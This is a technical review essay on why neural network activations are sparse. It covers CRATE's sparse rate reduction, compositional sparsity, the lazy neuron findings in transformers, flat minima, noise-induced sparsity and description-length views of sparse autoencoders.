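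A rival explanation is that brains are sparse because firing uses energy. Suppose exactly one of ten neurons is on at a time. The 10 possible patterns can carry about 3.3 bits. With five neurons on, there are 252 patterns and about 8 bits, but each active neuron carries only 1.6 bits. If only firing uses energy, the sparse code carries more bits per unit of energy. But suppose that keeping a neuron alive takes one unit and firing takes one more. The sparse code then uses 11 units and the dense one 15, so the dense code carries more bits per unit (0.53 against 0.30). *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* likewise reports that the ratio of signalling energy to fixed energy use matters, and says that nobody has yet confirmed the sparse coding hypothesis in the cortex.

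The energy explanation doesn't apply to transformers. In an ordinary matrix multiplication, multiplying by zero takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number, and the usual training loss doesn't penalize activity. Barlow's explanation might still apply, since redundancy is a property of the data, not the hardware.

### Layers as steps of an algorithm

Researchers get from a goal to a network by unrolling an algorithm that improves an answer in repeated steps, so that each layer of the network carries out one step. A standard algorithm for sparse coding is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. When the code has to be nonnegative, each step adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small constant from every entry and sets negative entries to zero. A layer that multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU does nearly the same thing.

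In 2018, Papyan and colleagues used this resemblance to build a theory of image networks called multilayer convolutional sparse coding. They assume that an image is x = D₁γ₁ with γ₁ sparse, that γ₁ = D₂γ₂ with γ₂ also sparse, and so on. The matrices are convolutional, which means that they repeat the same small patterns at every position. One can then estimate the codes in turn:

γ₁ ≈ ReLU(D₁ᵀx + b₁)

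γ₂ ≈ ReLU(D₂ᵀγ₁ + b₂)

These are also the formulas for running an ordinary convolutional network. The estimates identify the right entries if the true codes are sparse enough and the dictionary directions are distinct enough. Otherwise, a single step may make little progress toward the best code. In the SAE example with h = (3, 4), the best code was (0, 0, 4.5), but one ISTA step from zero with a step size of 1/4 gives (1.25, 1.75, 2.25), where all three latents are active.

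### Deriving CRATE

In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) from Yi Ma's group combined sparsity with compression to produce a transformer-like network called CRATE. In a longer paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) explain that networks derived from sparsity alone had struggled to perform competitively on large datasets.

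Let Z hold the activations of all N tokens, with one column of d numbers per token. The coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

It estimates how many bits it takes to record the tokens to within a precision ε, treating them as draws from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It grows as the tokens spread over more directions. CRATE also has K subspaces, each with p dimensions and axes given by a matrix Uₖ. The cost of recording the tokens by their coordinates in each subspace is

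Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ)

with p in place of d inside R. The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to make the following large:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Here ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. For example, suppose there are two tokens in two dimensions, the subspaces are the two axes, and ε is 1. If the tokens are (3, 0) and (0, 3), R is 3.32 bits and Rᶜ is 2.46, a difference of 0.86. If both tokens are (3, 0), R is 2.12 and Rᶜ is 1.66, a difference of 0.46. The objective therefore favours keeping the tokens distinct. Rotating the first pair of tokens and the subspaces together by 45° changes neither rate, but it raises the number of nonzero entries from 2 to 4. In this objective, sparsity only lines up the representation with the coordinate axes, and compression determines the rest of its structure.

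CRATE alternates between two steps. The attention step tries to reduce Rᶜ by moving against its gradient. With β = p/(Nε²), the gradient is

∇Rᶜ = β Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + βAₖ)⁻¹, where Aₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)

Aₖ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, as measured in subspace k. Inverting a matrix for every subspace is expensive, so Yu and colleagues replace (I + βAₖ)⁻¹ with I − βAₖ. They then apply softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights summing to one, so that each token draws mainly on similar tokens. The layer they build is

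Y = Z + β Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Aₖ)

This has the form of attention, with one head per subspace. The main difference is that the same matrix, Uₖᵀ, produces the queries, keys and values, whereas an ordinary head has a separate matrix for each.

The next step deals with the other two terms, λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z). The gradient of R is expensive too, so Yu and colleagues assume a square dictionary D whose columns are nearly at right angles. Rewriting the tokens in terms of D then leaves R roughly unchanged, and the task reduces to finding a sparse code. CRATE takes one ISTA step towards it, in the place where a transformer has its MLP:

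Z_next = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

Suppose a token is (3, 4) and the columns of D are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). With λ = 1, repeated ISTA steps would lead to the sparse code (4, 0). One step with η = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), which is closer to that code but not sparse. The next layer doesn't continue this calculation, because it has its own subspaces and dictionary, so CRATE takes one step on each of a series of related problems.

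### How well it performs

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with vision transformers (ViTs), which treat patches of an image as tokens. On ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, a CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters was 70.8% accurate, compared with 72.4% for a ViT with 22.1 million. The gap was wider at about 6 million parameters, where CRATE reached 66.7% and the ViT 71.5%. Enlarging CRATE to 77.6 million parameters raised its accuracy only to 71.3%.

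In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to the ISTA step. Three changes to that step raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5% under the same training. Making the dictionary four times as wide added 5.3 percentage points, giving the output its own matrix added 2.0, and adding the result to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream with it added 0.7. A larger version with smaller image patches reached 85.1%.

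With these changes, the block is much like an ordinary MLP with an extra ISTA step in the middle. The improvement could be evidence that ordinary MLPs were already doing approximate sparse coding, but it may equally have come from restoring parts that work well for other reasons. The ISTA step also now sparsifies only the list inside the block, rather than the stream itself.

In language modeling, *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes CRATE as performing close to GPT-2 at every size tested, though CRATE learned more slowly. Yang and colleagues report a clearer gap. Their improved model with 120 million parameters had a loss of 3.14, against 2.85 for a GPT-2 with 124 million. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, was therefore about 34% higher. They had completed only 55% of the planned training, so the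 final gap may be smaller.

### Whether the layers follow the derivation

A network derived from an objective needn't optimise it, especially after several approximations. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that CRATE's attention step moves tokens in a direction that increases Rᶜ, the term it is meant to reduce. The approximate gradient has two terms. Moving against the first shrinks the tokens and moving against the second enlarges them, but the layer keeps only the second. With a single token, the softmax weight is 1, so if β = 1 and the subspaces are at right angles and together span the whole space, the step turns z into 2z, which takes more bits to record. When Hu and colleagues stacked 12 such attention layers with random weights and fed them random tokens, Rᶜ rose at every layer.

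They then compared four versions of the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes:

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed, so that it compresses | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CRATE-T | As derived, but with the output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | Output matrix learned freely | 86.7% | 62.4% |

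The last row shows the network Yu and colleagues used in practice, which learns the output matrix freely because that made training much faster. Correcting the sign helped a lot, as one would expect if compression matters. But transposing the output matrix helped more, though the theory doesn't justify it, and replacing the derived matrix with a learned one helped most.

The evidence about whole networks also conflicts. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and the fraction of nonzero entries separately, on 1,000 ImageNet samples. In trained models, both fell from layer to layer in most cases, and more training made the decline clearer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment of CRATE, repeats this finding. Hu and colleagues instead measured the full objective, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. Before training, this value fell over roughly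 the first 9 of 12 layers and then rose. As training went on, it increased at nearly every layer of every version.

The findings can both be correct, because the two groups used different datasets and model sizes, and Yu and colleagues' two measurements leave out R(Z). Hu and colleagues' measure includes all three terms, so a trade-off among them can't explain the increase. Getting worse on one term alone would not be a serious problem. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that a sparse coding model can become less sparse as it learns. This can happen because the model also has to reconstruct its input. Hu and colleagues suggest that too much compression discards useful information and that training counteracts it. This is plausible, because the loss that trains CRATE's weights rewards correct classification, not sparse rate reduction.

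The objective is still relevant, however. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models of the CRATE family, half of them twice as wide as the rest. Among the narrower models, the objective's value correlated with the gap between training and validation loss more strongly than any other measure they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.445. Adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 86.67% to 86.79%.

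### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues base a different argument for sparsity as a principle on the function a network has to compute. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two.

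*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) reviews why this helps. To approximate an arbitrary function of d variables to within ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units, where m measures how smooth the function is. This exponential growth in d is known as the curse of dimensionality. If the function has the pairwise structure above, a deep network with the same structure needs only about (d − 1)ε^(−2/m) units. With d = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 700 units instead of 100 million.

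Poggio and Fraser argued in 2024 that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. The basic reason is that one can unroll a program that finishes in a reasonable number of steps into a circuit with a reasonable number of logic gates, each with two inputs. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) doubts that the idea applies to all practical problems, citing a body moving under the gravity of many others, whose path depends on all of them. But a simulation computes the force between two bodies at a time and adds up the results. The theorem allows many small parts, so this isn't a counterexample as long as the simulation is efficient.

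These results concern whether a suitable network exists, not whether training can find it. *Position* (2025), which argues that theories of deep learning must include compositional sparsity, makes this distinction explicitly. If, as much of cryptography assumes, there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions), then some small circuits can't be learned efficiently from examples. Some subclasses can be, including staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Each term adds one variable to the previous term, so a learner can discover the variables one at a time.

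If every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, as the theorem states, then compositional sparsity can't distinguish how transformers compute from how any other efficient program does. It also doesn't determine a unique set of parts. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (2022) notes that inserting an invertible function between two steps and undoing it in the next changes the parts but not the overall function. The paper also notes that limiting each part to a few inputs isn't enough to make a function easy to approximate. By a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, sums and one-variable functions can express any continuous function of many variables, but the one-variable functions may be too irregular to approximate efficiently.

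Compositional sparsity in a network means sparse connections, not sparse activations. A network that adds eight positive numbers in pairs needs seven units with two inputs each, and all seven are active on every input. Of the networks discussed so far, Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are the closest match. An ordinary transformer has dense weights. It could contain a sparse network as an approximation, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

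### From a derivation to an ordinary transformer

Even if the derivation of CRATE were flawless, ordinary transformers might not work the same way, because attention can be derived in many ways. Hu and colleagues list work that connects transformers to energy functions, associative memory, Bayesian inference, convex optimisation and systems of interacting particles. Several of these accounts could be true at once, but they can't all be the principle behind the architecture. Yu and colleagues' best reply is that objectives reverse-engineered to fit the transformer are usually too complicated to interpret, while theirs is simple. That is an advantage, but it matters less if the network used in practice departs from the objective.

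The transformer also came before the theory, so Yu and colleagues knew what they hoped to derive, and the resemblance isn't a successful prediction. Ordinary transformers differ from CRATE where the theory is specific. CRATE computes queries and keys with the same matrix, so before softmax the score between two tokens is the same in both directions. An ordinary head uses separate matrices, so it can give a high score from a closing quotation mark to the opening one without giving a high score in the other direction. The separate matrices also make the theory hard to test on ordinary models. Hu and colleagues point out that sparse rate reduction isn't properly defined for these models, because there is no single Uₖ to measure compression with.

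CRATE shows that a network designed around compression and sparsity can perform fairly well. This makes it more believable that ordinary transformers do something similar, but it's weak evidence that they do. It's even weaker evidence for the role of sparsity by itself, because sparsity has only a narrow role in CRATE's objective. CRATE's activations are also sparse partly because every layer includes a step designed to make them sparse. Ordinary transformers have no such step and no sparsity term in their usual training loss, so if their activations are sparse too, something else must explain it.

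## The case that sparsity is a by-product of training

The MLP activations of ordinary transformers become very sparse during training. One explanation is that training has this effect almost regardless of what the model is learning. If so, the number of inactive neurons is much stronger evidence about the training process than about how the model represents the world.

### How sparse the neurons are

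In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, and counted the nonzero outputs of its MLP neurons. Each of its 24 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons with ReLU. Before training, about half of them were active on any token, because random weights give the ReLU positive and negative inputs about equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 neurons per layer, with a range from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. A vision transformer (ViT) averaged 6.3%.

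A low average could come from a few neurons that are always active and many that never are. To rule this out, Li and colleagues ran a T5 model on about 410,000 tokens and looked at its first layer. Every neuron was active at some point, and about 93.5% of them were active on fewer than 10% of tokens.

Other transformers use their neurons less evenly. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. In its last layer, 3.0% of neurons were active on the average token, and 95.6% were active on at least one token in a batch of 8,192. In its first layer, the figures were 4.1% and 13.3%. The two layers are about equally sparse per token, but across the batch the first reuses a small group of neurons while the last uses nearly all of them.

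The amount of sparsity also varies between studies. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, trained a ReLU version of T5-Base on the same dataset and found 29.9% of neurons active, about eleven times Li and colleagues' figure. Both groups report usually training T5 for 100,000 steps, so training length doesn't obviously explain the gap.

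### Training on meaningless data

If sparse activations reflect structure in natural data, removing that structure should make them dense. Li and colleagues tested this on the ViT, which normally learns to classify photographs. They first replaced all the labels with random ones, unrelated to the photographs. Every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They got the same result when they replaced the photographs with random pixels.

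A large network can memorise a fixed set of random examples, so the sparsity in these tests could still have come from having more than enough capacity to fit the data. In a third test, Li and colleagues therefore gave the network a new random image with a new random label every time, so that it had nothing to learn or memorise. Some middle layers became denser than in normal training, with about 10% to 20% of neurons active, but still far below the 50% at the start of training.

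They found a more extreme case in small networks with a single hidden layer. After training on an endless supply of random images and labels, these networks had close to 0% of their neurons active and were 10% accurate, the same as guessing among ten classes. A network's neurons can therefore become very sparse even when the network has learned nothing.

The data still affect how sparse a network becomes. Making all the labels random, for example, made the ViT's early layers sparser and its later layers denser. But the tests show that neurons don't need natural data to become sparse. The tests used images, so the results could be different for a language model.

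### Why the first step lowers activations

Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity comes from training itself, and they prove a theorem about how it might begin. Consider a network whose last hidden layer feeds directly into the output:

f = Σᵢ ReLU(pᵢ) vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the input to neuron i's ReLU and vᵢ is the list of weights from that neuron to the output. The loss is half the squared distance between the output f and the correct answer y. If neuron k is active, raising pₖ slightly moves the output in the direction vₖ, so the gradient is

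∂loss/∂pₖ = (f − y) · vₖ = pₖ‖vₖ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₖ ReLU(pᵢ)(vᵢ · vₖ) − y · vₖ

Now average over the random values that the output weights could have had at the start of training. The weights of different neurons are unrelated, so vᵢ · vₖ averages zero. The weights also average zero and are independent of the correct answer, so y · vₖ averages zero too. Only the first term is left:

E[∂loss/∂pₖ] = pₖ E‖vₖ‖²

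This is positive whenever the neuron is active. Training moves against the gradient, so on average the first step lowers the activation.

For example, suppose one neuron is active with p = 2, the correct answer is 3, and the output weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the weight is 1, the output is 2 and the gradient is −1, which pushes the activation up. If the weight is −1, the output is −2 and the gradient is 5, which pushes the activation down five times as hard. The average gradient is 2, which pushes the activation down on average. In general, an untrained network's output is noise, and shrinking that noise reduces the error on average. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

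After the first training step, the weights are no longer independent of the answers, because that step adjusts them to fit the answers. In the example, a neuron whose weight has become 1 has a gradient of −1, so training now increases its activation. The percentage of active neurons in T5 kept falling for a while after the first step and then levelled off, so something other than the effect the theorem describes must sustain the decline. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer.

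The theorem also doesn't explain exact zeros. The average downward push is proportional to pₖ, so it shrinks as the activation approaches zero. But a neuron uses the same incoming weights for every input, so a change that lowers a strong activation on one input can push a weak activation on another below zero. ReLU then sets the weak activation to zero and blocks its gradient, so the second input no longer directly influences the neuron's weights.

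Wild and Anderson's results suggest that sparsity also has causes later in training and is not purely an accident of the first steps. In the first layer of their model, about 84% of neurons were active in the first batch but no longer in use at the end. Very few neurons in any layer dropped out during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence that neurons drop out because of what the model is learning, not because an unusually large update disables them.

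### Flat minima

Another proposed cause of sparsity is the noise in weight updates, which is present throughout training. Each update uses a small random batch of data, and researchers widely believe that the resulting noise drives networks out of sharp minima of the loss and into flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Inactive neurons make a minimum flatter because, when the input to a neuron's ReLU is well below zero, a small change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero and doesn't affect the loss.

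A network could reach a flat minimum through sparse activations, smaller weights, or weight matrices that barely transmit the disturbances that matter. In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue against the last two, because weights tend to grow during training and the matrices they examined have few directions in which the response is extremely weak. They conclude that sparsity must account for much of the flatness.

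The 2026 paper by Peng and colleagues replaces this argument by elimination with an equation. Let x be the input to an MLP on one token, and let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of neuron j. With ReLU, the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights is gⱼx if the neuron is active and zero if it isn't. The squared length of the gradient for all the incoming weights is therefore

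‖x‖² Σ gⱼ², summed over the active neurons

Averaging over the training data and rearranging gives

average number of active neurons = (average squared gradient) / (average of ‖x‖²gⱼ² over active neurons)

For cross-entropy loss, the numerator of this fraction equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves. When an input has several tokens, the same equation holds for a network with a separate copy of the weights for each token.

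The equation holds for dense ReLU networks as well as sparse ones, so the explanation for sparsity has to come from how the numerator and denominator change during training. Peng and colleagues measured both while training a ViT. The denominator grew faster than the numerator, so fewer neurons were active. For instance, if the numerator doubles while the denominator grows eightfold, the number of active neurons falls to a quarter. Because the numerator also grew, the loss became sharper by this measure as the neurons became sparser. This weakens the claim that flatness causes sparsity, and Peng and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for these changes.

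Peng and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing the activation function. A ReLU neuron's output is zero in the same region where its slope is zero, so experiments with ReLU can't be used to determine whether training favours zero output or zero slope. They designed functions whose flat section outputs 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero, and used them in a ViT. In most MLP blocks, at least 70% of neurons ended up on the flat section, even though this made most of their outputs nonzero. They had also modified the network to strengthen the effect, so the percentage itself may not carry over to ordinary training.

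This suggests that ReLU networks have so many zeros because ReLU happens to be flat where its output is zero. It doesn't show that every neuron in the modified networks was useful. A neuron resting at 1.6 carries no more information about the input than one resting at zero, and the next layer can cancel the constant with a bias. Although most of their outputs are nonzero, these networks are sparse if one counts only the outputs that differ from their resting value.

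### Noise that leaves sparsity behind

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added random noise to the inputs of networks during training. For example, suppose noise adds 1 to the input of a neuron's ReLU or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability. If the input is 2 without noise, the neuron outputs 3 or 1, so the noise gets through. If it is −2, the neuron outputs 0 either way. If it is 0, the neuron outputs 1 or 0, which is 0.5 too high on average. Neurons therefore transmit less noise if their inputs stay well below zero and they become strongly active only when their pattern is present.

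Bricken and colleagues show that noise in effect adds three goals to the loss: keeping neurons off, keeping their inputs far from the threshold, and making their incoming weights specialise in different patterns. Stronger noise led to fewer active neurons in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons that learned to remove noise from representations of photographs.

When Bricken and colleagues trained on the photographs' pixels instead, many neurons learned edge detectors like those that Olshausen, a co-author, had obtained in 1996 by penalizing activity. Training with noise can therefore produce these detectors without making sparsity a goal. They propose that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding, with energy savings as an added benefit.

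Next, they gradually removed the noise and kept training. The networks stayed sparse and performed as well as networks that had never seen noise. They repeated the experiment with small GPT-2 models, each with three MLP layers, adding the noise just before each MLP and removing it after 200,000 steps. At one noise level, the final models had 6%, 2% and 13% of neurons active in the three layers, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in models trained without noise. Performance did not differ significantly.

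This is some of the strongest evidence for the by-product view. The models had the same architecture, learned from the same text and performed about equally well, but one had up to nine times fewer active neurons in a layer. How sparse a model's neurons are therefore depends on its training history as well as the task and the data, and the effect of that history can last after its original cause has gone.

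It is less clear whether noise explains sparsity in ordinary models, because ordinary training doesn't add this kind of noise. Both papers by Peng and colleagues suggest that the randomness of small-batch training plays the same role. One of Bricken and colleagues' exceptions fits this idea. A network trained on an easy dataset kept about half of its neurons active despite the noise in its inputs. It was trained with a low learning rate and large batches, both of which make training less random.

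### Smooth and gated activations

The evidence is weaker for activation functions other than ReLU. GELU, a smooth function that many transformers use, turns an input of −3 into about −0.004. SiLU, the smooth function inside SwiGLU, turns it into about −0.14. Whether these neurons count as inactive depends on the cut-off. If outputs within 0.01 of zero count as inactive, only the GELU neuron is inactive. With a cut-off of 0.2, both are.

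Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by looking at the inputs to the activation function. Li and colleagues did this for BERT, an earlier Google language model, and found that the inputs shifted towards negative values during training with GELU, much as they did with ReLU. With tanh, which levels off at both −1 and 1, the model didn't become sparse and was less accurate. Bricken and colleagues also found that noise generally produced sparsity with GELU but not with tanh. The two groups' results differ for the sigmoid function, which behaved much like ReLU in Li and colleagues' BERT but didn't produce sparsity in Bricken and colleagues' networks.

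Gated MLPs such as SwiGLU compute two numbers for each neuron, g and u, and output SiLU(g) × u. If g = −3 and u = 10, the output is about −1.4, even though SiLU(g) is fairly small. If g = 3 and u = 0.001, the output is about 0.003, even though SiLU(g) is large. Looking only at g would misclassify the first neuron as inactive and the second as active. Peng and colleagues' equation also doesn't apply directly, because it assumes one matrix of incoming weights and gated MLPs have two.

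The standard models that Peng and colleagues (2026) measured are ReLU networks. Besides the T5 result, they found 8.7% of neurons active in a ViT trained on ImageNet, 5.7% in another vision transformer, and 3.9% in a larger ViT trained on pictures of places. These results confirm that sparsity is common in ReLU transformers, but they apply to gated language models such as Llama 3 only by analogy. Peng and colleagues cite a proposal to bring ReLU back in large language models because smoother functions produce too few zeros to speed up computation.

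### Polysemantic neurons without crowding

Training could also cause polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In the toy model of superposition, features share neurons because there are more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Features sometimes share neurons anyway because of the random initial weights. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

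For example, suppose an autoencoder like the one in the toy model has an L1 penalty on its hidden activations, and a feature has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons. The feature's readout strength is the sum of the squared weights, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A single weight of 1 on one neuron gives the same readout but reduces the penalty from 1.4 to 1. Training therefore tends to concentrate each feature on one neuron, often the one where its weight started largest.

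At initialization, two features may both have their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have opposite signs and the features never occur together, the final ReLU can recover each feature perfectly. Separating them would then not reduce the loss, even if other neurons are free.

Such collisions are likely even when there are many more neurons than features. If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of shared pairs. Starting from different random weights would change which features share a neuron, so comparing several training runs of increasing width could help distinguish accidental sharing from crowding.

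Capacity allocation, which Scherlis and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a different account. It doesn't remove the pressure from limited space, but it explains why some features share dimensions while others don't. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, as if it had a whole dimension to itself. In the pentagon from the toy model, each feature has a capacity of 0.4, so the five together use exactly the two dimensions available. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

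The best allocation gives each extra unit of capacity to the feature for which it reduces the loss most. The most important features may then get a full dimension each, while the least important get none and those in between share dimensions. The amount of sharing depends on the number of features and on how quickly the benefit of extra capacity declines. If there are enough dimensions for every feature, this account doesn't require any sharing, but incidental polysemanticity can still occur.

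A neuron can also look polysemantic because of how researchers choose their examples. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may have different meanings but contain the same word. A neuron that activates on text about both river banks and savings banks might just be detecting the word "bank".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that polysemantic responses can't show why features are mixed. To show that a layer is in superposition, one must recover more features from it than it has dimensions.

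### Separating causes from consequences

To test whether something causes sparsity, researchers have to change it and see whether sparsity changes too. Li and colleagues varied the training data, and Bricken and colleagues varied the noise. Peng and colleagues cite a similar experiment on flatness by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who trained networks with a method that explicitly seeks flat minima and found that the networks became sparser.

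Peng and colleagues also tried to increase sparsity by changing the quantities in their equation. They kept the MLP's inputs large, added separate biases for different tokens to make training noisier, and used an activation function whose slope jumps at zero and then increases. Together, these changes reduced the share of active neurons from 8.7% to 5.5% in a ViT and from 29.9% to 18.0% in T5-Base. The ViT's accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and T5's loss improved slightly. These results support using the equation to design sparser models, but they don't isolate the effect of flatness, because the new activation function could affect sparsity in other ways.

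Testing what sparsity does requires changing it. Li and colleagues trained a ViT that kept only the 128 largest activations in each MLP layer. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary version. On images with added Gaussian noise, the figures were 42.3% and 39.5%. Noise can make a network sparse, but this result shows that sparsity can also make a network more robust to noise, so it may be useful even if it begins as a side effect.

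The evidence from unused neurons is harder to interpret. Wild and Anderson paused training at step 50,000 of 1,000,000, when about 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a batch, and forced those neurons to stay at zero from then on. This made no statistical difference to accuracy, whereas forcing the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero made performance collapse. But when they trained a smaller model, with only as many neurons in each layer as the first model had ended up using, it performed substantially worse. It also left a similar fraction of its neurons unused. In the first layer, for example, the original model used 23% of its neurons and the smaller model used 18%. The fraction in use therefore doesn't measure how many neurons a model needs. Neurons that end up unused may still help early in training.

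None of this shows how many features are active. As in the four-number example, many active features can produce a single nonzero entry. If a layer of ReLU neurons has one neuron for each combination of ten yes-or-no features, and each feature is present half the time, five features are active on average but only one of the 1,024 neurons is. The opposite is also possible, as in Newgas's networks, which used all their neurons to compute ANDs of rare inputs.

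The lazy neuron experiments therefore remove one argument for superposition, but they don't refute it, because superposition is a claim about directions in activation space. SAE latents call for the same caution, because researchers can also obtain them from randomly initialised transformers. A better test would compare models that differ in neuron sparsity but not in data or performance, such as Bricken and colleagues' GPT-2 models, and check whether they represent and use the same features. If they do, the number of active neurons is largely incidental to what the models represent; otherwise, the training conditions that make neurons sparse also influence which features a model learns.

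## The case that sparsity stands in for short descriptions

Some researchers value sparsity only because it tends to make explanations short. In their view, a good explanation of a network's activations describes them accurately in few bits, and L0 is a rough guide to the number of bits. This idea comes from minimum description length (MDL), a statistical version of Occam's razor. Among models that fit the data equally well, the best one under MDL is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with the data. Sparse descriptions are often short, but not always, and when they aren't, these researchers prefer a short description to a sparse one.

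Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs by imagining that one person has to send a model's activations to another. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latents for each token, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits to keep the error within a limit the two have agreed on.

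### Counting the bits

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) split this cost into four parts. For a dictionary of n latents, of which k are active, the number of bits per token is

log₂ C(n, k) + values + error + dictionary/N

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n, so the first term is the length needed to specify which latents are active. The second term covers how active they are, and the third covers correcting the remaining error to the agreed precision. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its length is divided among the N tokens.

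L0 measures only k, the number of active latents. Suppose one SAE activates 64 of its 65,536 latents on each token, and another activates 50 of 1,048,576. The second is sparser, but specifying its active latents takes about 786 bits, compared with 728 for the first, because each latent takes more bits to identify in the larger dictionary.

The other terms can reverse this result. Suppose both SAEs have the same error, each value takes 7 bits, and each dictionary direction consists of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each. For a billion tokens, the costs per token are:

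| Bits per token | 64 of 65,536 | 50 of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 728 | 786 |
| Their values | 448 | 350 |
| Share of the dictionary | 2 | 34 |
| Total, without the error | 1,178 | 1,170 |

The sparser code is now slightly shorter, because it has 14 fewer values to send. If the dictionary's bits are spread over half as many tokens, the sparser code is longer again, at 1,205 bits against 1,180. If each value takes 4 bits or fewer, it is longer even without counting the dictionary. So L0 alone doesn't determine which description is shorter.

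### As sparse as possible

The sparsest possible SAE has one latent for every activation in the dataset. Its L0 is 1 and its reconstruction is perfect, but its dictionary is just a copy of the data, so it has no latent for an activation outside the dataset.

Description length rules out an SAE with a separate latent for every token, but only if the dictionary counts towards the total. With a billion tokens, stating which latent is active takes only 30 bits per token. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, so at 7 bits per number, each token's dictionary entry adds 5,376 bits. The total is about 5,406 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations without an SAE.

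Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison with a simpler formula, which leaves out the dictionary:

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits per value and D is the number of latents. For a publicly available GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token. The paper's extreme case has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The reported figure for this case is 13,993 bits, but it seems to come from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest of the three descriptions, although it has the advantage of being allowed some error. It explains 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

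### When to split a feature

The extreme case is artificial, but a milder version occurs in practice. When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but others, such as dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, mostly use up space in the dictionary.

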